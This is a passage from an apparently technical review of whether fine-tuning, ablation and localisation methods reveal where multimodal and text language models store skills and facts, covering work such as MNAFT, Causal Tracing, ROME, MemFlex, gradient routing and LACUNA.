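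The connector is the clearest example of why improving a model by training one part doesn't show that the part stores the task knowledge. In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) to classify leaf diseases, textures, skin diseases and pictures of disasters. In one version they trained only the connector, which has about 20 million weights. On textures, the model's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, rose from 0.19 to 0.45. They then trained a small separate classifier on the connector's output to measure how much information it held about the image categories. This classifier scored lower with the trained connector than with the original on all four datasets, falling from 0.64 to 0.47 on textures.

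Verma and colleagues infer that the frozen language model recognises the textures and diseases, and that training the connector just helps the model use knowledge it already has. The original scores fit this well. A classifier scored 0.64 using the connector's output, while the model itself scored 0.19, so the information was available but unused.

But their classifier underestimates how much information the connector passes on. On skin diseases, the model with the trained connector scored 0.29, while the classifier scored only 0.22 from the same connector's output. The language model gets all its information about a picture through the connector, so the output must have contained information that the classifier missed. Training may have made the connector's output easier for the language model to use but harder for a small classifier. Either way, which part was trained did not reliably show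 where the model recognises skin diseases.

More recent evidence also suggests that the connector learns little detail. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that training the connector on 10% to 20% of the usual 558,000 image-caption pairs gives most of the benefit of its full initial training. Setting its weights from summary statistics of the image and text vectors, without any training, worked almost as well as the full initial training.

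### Larger gaps in other models

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, compared the modules on much more data. They taught three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in pictures and telling the time from clocks. The first number in each cell of the table is the average gain on a skill just after training on it, in percentage points, and the second is the change on eight other benchmarks at the end of the sequence.

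| Trained part | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder* | +9.6 / −10.8 | +0.1 / −13.4 | +12.1 / −6.2 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 / −23.3 | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Attention blocks | +24.9 / −0.6 | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| MLP neurons | +31.1 / −15.7 | +34.9 / −16.3 | +17.7 / −10.9 |
| MLP neurons, input weights only | +30.5 / −2.1 | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

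*With the connector in LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL.

In all three models, training the language model produced larger gains than training the vision side. This agrees with the direction of the MNAFT result, but the size of the difference varies widely. In LLaVA-NeXT, vision training produced almost no gain. In Qwen2.5-VL, a larger version of the model used for MNAFT, the gain from vision training was 72% as large as the gain from language training.

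Learning rates may explain some of this variation. For the two LLaVA models, Zhu and colleagues followed earlier practice and trained the vision parts at a lower rate than the language parts (0.000002 against 0.000005). For Qwen2.5-VL they used the same rate throughout, and the vision side did best in that model. The vision encoder is also much smaller than the language model. In LLaVA-OneVision it has about 0.4 billion weights, compared with about 6.5 billion in the language model's attention and MLP blocks. Training the language model as a whole was usually more effective in these experiments, but they don't show that each of its weights is more useful.

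*Hallucination at a Glance* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained two Qwen models to describe small differences between nearly identical pictures, such as an extra object or a changed colour. It trained either the vision encoder alone or the encoder and language model together, then tested the models on seven measures of visual ability. Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 54.4 before training, 54.9 after vision training and 56.3 after joint training. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages were 55.5, 57.2 and 58.5. Vision training alone produced 31% of the gain from joint training in the older model and 56% in the newer one.

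The experiments didn't include a language-only version, so we can't tell which module is better to train alone. The averages also hide differences between tests, and joint training doesn't always improve on vision training alone. For Qwen2.5-VL, vision training raised the counting score from 50.0 to 55.0, and joint training raised it to 59.2. But on MMVP, a benchmark of pictures that image encoders easily confuse, vision training raised the score from 27.3 to 31.3, while joint training raised it only to 28.0.

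### Learning without changing what neurons write

Models can learn new skills while their neurons stay unchanged. Training only the attention blocks, which contain no neurons in the sense used here, taught LLaVA-OneVision almost four-fifths as much as training the whole language model, and taught Qwen2.5-VL 96% as much. Jin and colleagues' model also did most of its learning about images with its neurons frozen.

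The last row of the table is even more relevant to MNAFT, whose mask lets all the weights of a chosen neuron change. In that row, Zhu and colleagues trained only the neurons' input weights and froze their output weights. LLaVA-OneVision still learned nearly as much as with all its MLP weights trainable, and it lost only 2.1 points on other benchmarks instead of 15.7. So the model could learn most of the new skills by changing when its neurons were active, without changing what each neuron contributes when active.

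This doesn't mean that the skills are stored in the input weights. Gurgurov and colleagues found that output weights change more when both are trained. Freezing the output weights also leaves a third fewer weights to train, which could reduce the damage to other abilities. Freezing one of the two sets of input weights instead would test whether training fewer weights explains the result.

Zhu and colleagues had predicted the result because they think the damage comes from the counting task's answers, which are all numbers, so training on them could make numbers more likely in every answer. To test this, they asked the model to caption 100 unrelated pictures and measured the highest probability it gave to any of 38 number tokens at each position. The higher this probability was, the worse the model did on other benchmarks (a rank correlation of −0.84 across training steps and methods). After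 its MLP neurons were trained on counting, one model captioned a picture with "There are 2 photos in the photo". It could still recognise the contents of pictures but described them in the wrong form.

Some of the lost abilities came back without further training on them. When Zhu and colleagues trained all of LLaVA-OneVision on counting, its average on the other benchmarks fell from 76% to 63%. After they trained it on medical questions, which have more varied answers, the average was back at 74%. The model must have kept most of the knowledge behind those scores even when the scores dropped. Forgetting is therefore a poor measure of where knowledge is stored. If training some neurons damages an old skill, the knowledge may still be in the network, but a new habit of answering may keep the model from using it.

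### The middle of the language model

It also matters which layers within the language model are trained. Palacios and colleagues nearly matched full fine-tuning by training only the middle layers. They chose these layers after two kinds of intervention. In one, they copied the image vectors unchanged past several layers and stopped the text positions from attending to them in those layers. In the other, they only blocked that attention and let the layers update the image vectors as usual.

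The models kept more than 90% of their performance on image tasks when their first six layers were bypassed in this way. Bypassing five layers did the most harm around layer 8 in LLaVA-7B and around layer 16 in OneVision-4B. Both are inside the ranges that later proved good to train, which were layers 6 to 16 in LLaVA-7B and 8 to 25 in OneVision-4B. Unlike in the fact-editing experiments of Hase and colleagues, testing which layers the models used did help identify good layers to train.

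The number of layers can't explain the middle layers' advantage. In LLaVA, the middle range has 11 layers and the rest of the language model has 21, and in OneVision both have 18. Palacios and colleagues also trained blocks of eight consecutive layers at different depths, and blocks in the early-to-middle part of the network worked best.

However, the middle layers' advantage in LLaVA may come partly from the damage that training the outer layers does to the model. Training the outer layers lowered LLaVA's score on a text-only test of common-sense questions to 41.9%, compared with 60.5% after full training and 61.4% after middle-layer training. In OneVision, training the outer layers did not reduce text performance overall, and the middle layers' advantage on image tasks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.2 in LLaVA. The connector was also trainable in every version, and so was the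 image encoder in OneVision. A version with all the language layers frozen would show how much those parts learned by themselves.

The last layers seem to learn especially poorly when trained alone. Zhu and colleagues trained only the last 5 of the 28 layers in LLaVA-OneVision's language model, and it learned very little. Training only the first 23 taught it about as much as training all 28, with less forgetting. Yet when they trained the whole language model, the last four or five layers accounted for most of the change in its output probabilities. A researcher who looked for the new skill in the layers that changed the output most would therefore have picked layers that can hardly learn it alone.

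### Neurons whose loss stops the model

Neuron ablation gives different results again. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, switched off increasing numbers of units in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with about 7 billion parameters. They chose units by strength of activation in LLaVA and by activation times gradient in InstructBLIP. The models described pictures of ten kinds of objects. Lu and colleagues counted a language failure when perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose at least tenfold in one step and the description no longer matched the picture. For the vision parts, they looked for descriptions that no longer matched the picture but were still fluent.

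| Part | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model neurons | 5 of 352,256 | 1,200–10,600 of 352,256 | All text |
| Connector | 2,500–4,000 of 4,096 | 30–150 of 9,216 | Seeing |
| Image encoder | 17,500–30,000 of 98,304 | 20,000–62,500 of 239,616 | Seeing |

Switching off five neurons in LLaVA's language model was enough to make it produce nothing but markers for the end of the text. Random sets of the same size had a negligible effect. (An even smaller figure, four, refers to entries of an MLP block's output, not to neurons.)

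The damage was general, since the same five neurons caused the collapse for all ten kinds of objects and the models also failed on prompts without pictures. So these neurons are no more likely to store knowledge about pictures than the three units that Qin and colleagues masked in a text-only model. All the picture prompts were requests for a description, so the experiment can't show whether other neurons matter only for particular tasks.

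Lu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the main structural weakness. That is true of producing text, but the result was close to inevitable, because a model with a damaged encoder still has an intact language model and should still be able to write fluent sentences. For vision, the weakest part of InstructBLIP is the connector, where switching off as few as 30 units was enough to break the ability. LLaVA's much simpler connector had to lose most of its units before the same happened. Which module matters most therefore depends on the ability and on the model's design.

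In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ablation and training identify different layers. Three of the five critical neurons are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30, counting from zero, and both layers are outside the range that Palacios and colleagues found best to train. Their tests of which layers the model uses don't conflict with this, because those tests interfered only with the processing of image vectors, whereas switching off a neuron affects every position in the prompt, including those that hold ordinary words.

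### Whether seeing or language is the obstacle

The five skills that Zhu and colleagues taught require different things from the two modules. The next table shows the gains when they trained LLaVA-OneVision on one skill at a time, starting from the original model each time.

| Trained part | Birds | Counting | Medical | Reading text | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 53.7 | 52.4 | 36.3 | 76.0 | 1.1 |
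| Connector | +5.7 | +4.2 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Vision encoder | +16.1 | +11.6 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +12.7 |
| Whole language model | +40.0 | +16.3 | +26.8 | +3.5 | +72.6 |
| Everything | +37.0 | +19.0 | +27.4 | +3.4 | +79.8 |

Training only the vision layers gained 71% as much as training only the language layers on counting, the highest share for any skill, and 14% as much on medical questions, the lowest. This fits the idea that the vision encoder matters more when the hard part of a task is visual. Counting and clock reading were also the only two skills on which training the whole model clearly beat training only the language layers.

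The type of task doesn't reliably show which part of the model is the obstacle, though. Telling the time from a picture of a clock looks like a test of vision, but training only the language model raised accuracy from 1.1% to 73.7%. The frozen encoder must already have represented the positions of the hands well enough, and the language model had to learn how to turn them into a time. This corresponds to the case in the ß example where e is small but not zero.

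Palacios and colleagues measured how much a benchmark depends on its pictures by removing them:

$$\text{image reliance} = \frac{\text{score with image} - \text{score without image}}{\text{score with image}}$$

For example, InternVL2-8B's image reliance is 0.74 on MMBench, a broad test of questions about pictures, and 0.13 on MMMU, which has college-level questions that the model can often answer from the text alone. Averaged over four models, benchmarks with higher image reliance tended to benefit more from training the middle layers than the outer ones (a rank correlation of about 0.5). But these layers are all in the language model, and a task can depend heavily on its picture without being limited by the vision encoder.

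In picture translation, the untrained model scored about 7 METEOR points higher on ECOIT when the prompt supplied the text, so difficulty reading the text in the picture seems to have lowered its score by roughly that much. Training only the vision layers raised the score to 57.3, above the 51.9 that the untrained model reached with the text supplied. On OPUS-MIT-5M, the corresponding scores were 65.9 and 60.9. The vision layers therefore probably learned more than reading. Their output is part of the language model's context, so training could have shaped that output to make the frozen language model translate in the style of the references, much as a better prompt might. Part of the gap may also come from the different prompts or from useful information in the rest of the picture.

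If so, even a skill that sounds purely linguistic can be taught through the vision layers, just as the language model can learn to read clocks. In the MNAFT comparison, Li and colleagues ran the language-only and vision-only versions only on ECOIT and OPUS-MIT-5M, where supplying the text made little or no difference. Reading is a much greater obstacle on MIT-10M, where supplying the text more than doubled the untrained model's METEOR scores, so the comparison would be more informative there.

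Before training only the language layers or only the vision layers on MIT-10M, an experimenter could train a small separate network to read the printed words from the frozen vision encoder's output. If this network succeeded, the output would already contain the necessary information, and training only the language layers should work well. If it failed but a similar network given the raw pixels succeeded, the encoder would probably be losing the letters, and training the vision layers should have a clear advantage.

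## Do localisation methods find where knowledge is stored?

Localisation methods try to link knowledge or behaviour to particular layers, neurons or weights, which is a finer-grained way to look for a skill than training whole modules. MNAFT's scoring stage is one example. Most tests of these methods use facts in text-only models because facts are easy to check, for example by seeing whether a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle".

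### Tracing a fact and then editing it

Causal Tracing, the method that Hase and colleagues tested, needs three runs of the model for each fact. In the first run, the model reads the sentence about the Space Needle unchanged and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. The third run has the same noise, but the experimenter copies in the MLP outputs of a few adjacent layers, at one position in the sentence, from the first run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restores:

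$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

For example, if the copied outputs raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. In GPT-J, the effect peaked at different layers for different facts. Popular editing methods change layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the effect peaked outside that range, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

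Hase and colleagues then edited the same facts with ROME, which changes the output weights of one MLP block to make the model give a chosen false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

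The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

Taken alone, that comparison is a slightly unfair test of tracing. When almost all edits succeed, there is little variation to predict, and much of it probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But they also tried other changes, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty of room for tracing to explain more, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. One of its best results came when the edit had to produce the right answer despite the noise, which is almost the same problem as tracing.

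Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. They hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

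This is a defence of tracing, but it undermines a common way of confirming a localisation. Researchers often find some neurons, change them, and treat the resulting change in behaviour as evidence that they found the right ones. If a change elsewhere would have worked as well, the result is not evidence for the localisation.

Tracing could also be a worse guide than other methods. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that researchers can edit and remove knowledge more precisely if they first identify the components that carry out a specific mechanism.

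### Removing knowledge from the right weights

Unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model, seems likely to depend more on finding the right weights than adding a false answer does. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) makes this argument for its method, MemFlex, which uses gradients to select the parts of a model to change. The paper says MemFlex preserves other knowledge well because its localisation is precise.

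In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared MemFlex and two other selection methods with random selection. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B forget 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Each method selected 10% of the neurons, and training changed only those neurons' output weights.

A removal method can look good simply because it was more or less aggressive than another. To avoid this, they mixed the weights from before and after removal in 21 proportions:

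$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}, \qquad \alpha = 0,\ 0.05,\ \ldots,\ 1$$

For each mixture, they measured how much the model had forgotten and how much it had retained, then took the area under the resulting curve. Larger areas are better.

| Neurons selected by | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activation strength | 0.522 | 0.542 |
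| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random selection did best in both models, although its lead over WAGLE in Llama was smaller than the variation between random sets. It also did best on a second measure, which compares forgetting when each model retains 95% of its general ability. The activation rule multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its output weights, much like the score Jin and colleagues used to sort neurons in a multimodal model.

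These results might mean only that the three methods choose the wrong neurons. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they knew the right ones. They first trained all of a model's weights on the facts to keep. Then they picked a random 10% of the neurons and taught the model the facts to remove by changing only those neurons' output weights. They then tried to remove these facts by changing either the same neurons or a different random 10%.

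Knowing the location gave no reliable advantage. Across two models, four removal methods and two measures, using the right neurons gave better results in nine of the 16 comparisons and using the wrong ones did in seven. No difference came close to statistical significance (the smallest p-value was 0.31). Five runs per condition could miss a small advantage, but not the large one that the argument for localised unlearning leads us to expect.

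The removal methods may have failed to use the information about where the facts were stored, because they evaluate a model only by its answers. Lee and colleagues tested this in Llama by training each layer's MLP output to match that of the model that had never learned the facts. Even then, changing the wrong neurons reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

### Why the location must be fixed in advance

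Without planted facts, it is hard to tell whether a localisation method has failed. Attribution methods often disagree, and when two do agree, it may only be because they share a bias, such as favouring neurons with large activations.

Chang and colleagues avoided this problem with 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models they used had older training data. For each sentence, they drew a small random set of neurons from all layers and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence. A localisation method then had to pick k% of the neurons in each layer. Its score is

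$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{planted neurons that it picked}}{\text{all planted neurons}}$$

Random picking would give a recall of about k%.

This experiment tests neuron-scoring rules directly, and its results are more favourable to them than those of the unlearning experiments. Chang and colleagues found all five methods they tried promising. The best was Hard Concrete, which they adapted from pruning. The methods ranked in the same order in a second test, which switched off the selected neurons to see whether a model lost a text it had memorised in pretraining. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected made the model forget 57.7% of the text's tokens on average. But every method also damaged the model's memory of other texts, so the neurons weren't specific to one text.

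MNAFT's score was not among the five, and there is a reason to expect it to struggle with knowledge that a model has learned well. As before, write h_i(t) for a neuron's activation at token t, v_i for its output weights, and q(t) for the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP block's output. If training has brought v_i to a minimum of the loss, the gradient for v_i is zero:

$$\sum_t h_i(t)\,q(t) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_t h_i(t)\,\big(q(t)\cdot v_i\big) = 0$$

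The second sum adds the neuron's signed Taylor scores. For a neuron that holds a fully learned fact, these scores cancel exactly. MNAFT prevents the cancellation by taking absolute values before averaging. But if the model already predicts every token almost perfectly, each q(t) is close to zero, and so is every neuron's score. The Taylor score therefore depends heavily on the tokens that the model gets wrong. This may make it useful for choosing what to train, but it is a poor way to find knowledge the model has already mastered.

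### Deciding where a model learns something

Experimenters can also choose the location while a model is learning everything else. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient masks that depend on the training example, so different kinds of example can update different parts of the network. In MNAFT, the same neurons may change whatever the picture shows.

In their simplest experiment, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructed the pictures from them. Pictures of 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only the second 16. A separate decoder that received only the second 16 numbers learned to reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. The digits don't naturally separate into these two groups. When the researchers trained an ordinary version of the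 network on only one group, its 32 numbers were also good enough to reconstruct the other group.

They also trained a 303-million-parameter language model so that, when the next word was "California", learning in layers 6 to 18 could affect only the first entry of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the restriction had never applied to them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Evidently, an arbitrary choice of location early in training can attract related knowledge later. So even if a localisation method correctly finds that knowledge is concentrated in some neurons, those neurons may not have been especially suitable for it.

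The same technique made it possible to remove knowledge. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the researchers added extra neurons, directed learning from stories about forests and trees into those neurons, and deleted them after training. In an online discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers acknowledged that the technique hurt the model's performance a lot, and suggested that masking individual weights instead of activations would work much better.

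### Planting personal facts in random weights

*LACUNA* masked individual weights in this way in much larger models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers randomly selected 1,200 fictitious people from PANORAMA, an existing collection of synthetic profiles with details such as email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a separate, random 5% of the weights. None of these weights came from the input embeddings, the normalisation layers or the last two transformer blocks. They then continued the models' pretraining on a mixture of ordinary text and texts about these people. Ordinary text could change every weight, but a text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group.

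The models memorised many of the details, though fewer than with unrestricted training, and their general abilities stayed about the same. In early tests, random sets of whole neurons and attention heads had worked about as well as scattered weights. So training can confine knowledge to an arbitrary set of weights, or even of neurons, if the set is large enough. With 2% of the weights per group, which is over 100 million weights in the larger model, neither model memorised the details to a useful degree.

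Three of the six groups were to be forgotten and three retained. The localisation score measures whether a removal method changed the weights of the groups to be forgotten more than other weights. It is the probability that a random weight from those groups ranks above a random weight from outside them, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average. The researchers ranked the weights in several ways, such as by the size of the change or by how far it reversed the original learning, and reported each removal method's best score.

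The table shows results for email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model. AlphaEdit edits MLP output weights in a few layers, MemFlex changes selected modules, and SimNPO can change the whole model. The last method, OracleGrad, uses a simple removal algorithm but is given the true location and changes only the weights there.

| Method | Localisation score | Tokens of removed answers still correct | Tokens of retained answers still correct |
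|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

For all four kinds of detail and both model sizes, the ordinary methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516, and OracleGrad between 0.910 and 0.915. OracleGrad's high score is no achievement, since it could not change any other weights. (It may be below 1 because some weights inside the mask didn't change. If 83% of them changed and the rest tied with the weights outside, the score would be 0.915.)

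The ordinary methods did change the models' behaviour. In the larger model, MemFlex, with a localisation score of 0.500, left 1.6% of the tokens in the removed email addresses correct, the same as OracleGrad. It did more damage than OracleGrad, because the probability that the model gave to the retained answers as a whole fell to almost zero. SimNPO also removed most of the information, but it lowered the larger model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5. A method can therefore suppress an answer without finding where the model stores it, though often with more damage.

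### What the localisation score can't measure

The score is a weaker test of neuron-scoring rules than it seems. The planted weights are scattered at random, so the weights to be forgotten make up about 15% of every sizeable part of the network. If a method changed all the weights of some neurons by the same amount and left the rest alone, it would change the same share of the planted weights as of the others, and it would score 0.5 whichever neurons it chose. MNAFT would also score about 0.5, unless training happened to change the planted weights within its chosen neurons more than the other weights there.

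MemFlex and AlphaEdit have the same limit because they select modules or layers. The researchers found that neither method was more precise within the parts it had selected. This shows that the methods' changes didn't follow the planted weights, but it can't show that the methods chose the wrong modules. The neuron-level test by Chang and colleagues is a better template for evaluating MNAFT's scoring stage.

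### Does removal from the right place last longer?

*LACUNA* also tests whether removed information comes back when a model is trained further on other data. For email addresses, much of it returned after MemFlex and AlphaEdit, some after SimNPO and least after OracleGrad. We would expect this if the ordinary methods hide a fact but leave it in the weights.

However, the link between location and durability is not consistent. SimNPO's localisation score was near chance, but its removal of phone and driver's licence numbers lasted as well as OracleGrad's. MemFlex's removal of phone numbers also lasted in the larger model, where none returned.

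OracleGrad is given the correct location, but it also differs from the other methods in its removal algorithm and in how many weights it changes. The researchers didn't isolate the effect of location by running the same algorithm on an equally large random set of the wrong weights. Lee and colleagues did make that comparison and found no advantage in using the right location, but they didn't test whether the removed facts returned after further training. The right location could therefore matter little for the answers a model gives immediately after removal but a lot for how long the removal lasts.

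### When the best place to intervene is somewhere else

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted invented facts in either Qwen2.5-7B's own weights or a LoRA module. Their localisation score identified the right place very well (AUROC 0.981). But when they tried to remove 36 facts, changing the LoRA module worked better for 35 of them. Changing the place where the fact was stored worked better for only 17 of the 36.

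If each place held half the facts, as the design suggests, and one place nearly always does better, an agreement of about half is almost guaranteed. The experiment therefore shows that LoRA was so much easier to train for this purpose that this outweighed any benefit of changing the weights that held the fact, but it doesn't show that location never matters.

Qian and colleagues also compared ten ways of selecting neurons' output weights, one of them random, in the larger LACUNA model. They scored each by how much the model forgot minus the damage to other knowledge. With one removal algorithm, random selection scored 5.11 and the other methods scored 5.09 to 6.54. With another, random selection came last at 1.04, and the others scored 1.32 to 1.75. The better methods can't have scored higher by including many more of the planted weights, because about 614 of each neuron's 4,096 output weights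 belong to the groups to be forgotten, and that number would rarely fall outside 570 to 660 by chance. These methods may have found neurons whose planted weights had changed more during learning, or neurons that were easier to train.

The ranking also depended on the removal algorithm. A method called Projected Causal came first with one algorithm and eighth with the other. How someone later tries to remove an email address can't affect where the model stores it, so at most one of these rankings could reflect storage. On questions about invented authors, like those Lee and colleagues used, random selection beat seven of the other nine methods with both algorithms.

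### Planted facts and natural skills

In all these experiments, the researchers forced a model to store something in a particular place. Ordinary pretraining has no such restriction, and *LACUNA* acknowledges that knowledge may not be very localised in models trained in the usual way. Lee and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether their findings extend to models that learned the facts with all their weights. They chose 10% of the neurons partly because training that many worked about as well as training the whole model, but full training might still store the facts differently.

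A skill also differs from a fact. An invented phone number has little to do with anything else the model knows, so a small addition can hold it. Translating the German text on a package requires reading the letters, knowing the words and building an English sentence, and the model uses each of these abilities for many other tasks. Finding the weights that hold a planted phone number is therefore only weak evidence that a method can find the neurons that hold the ability to translate.
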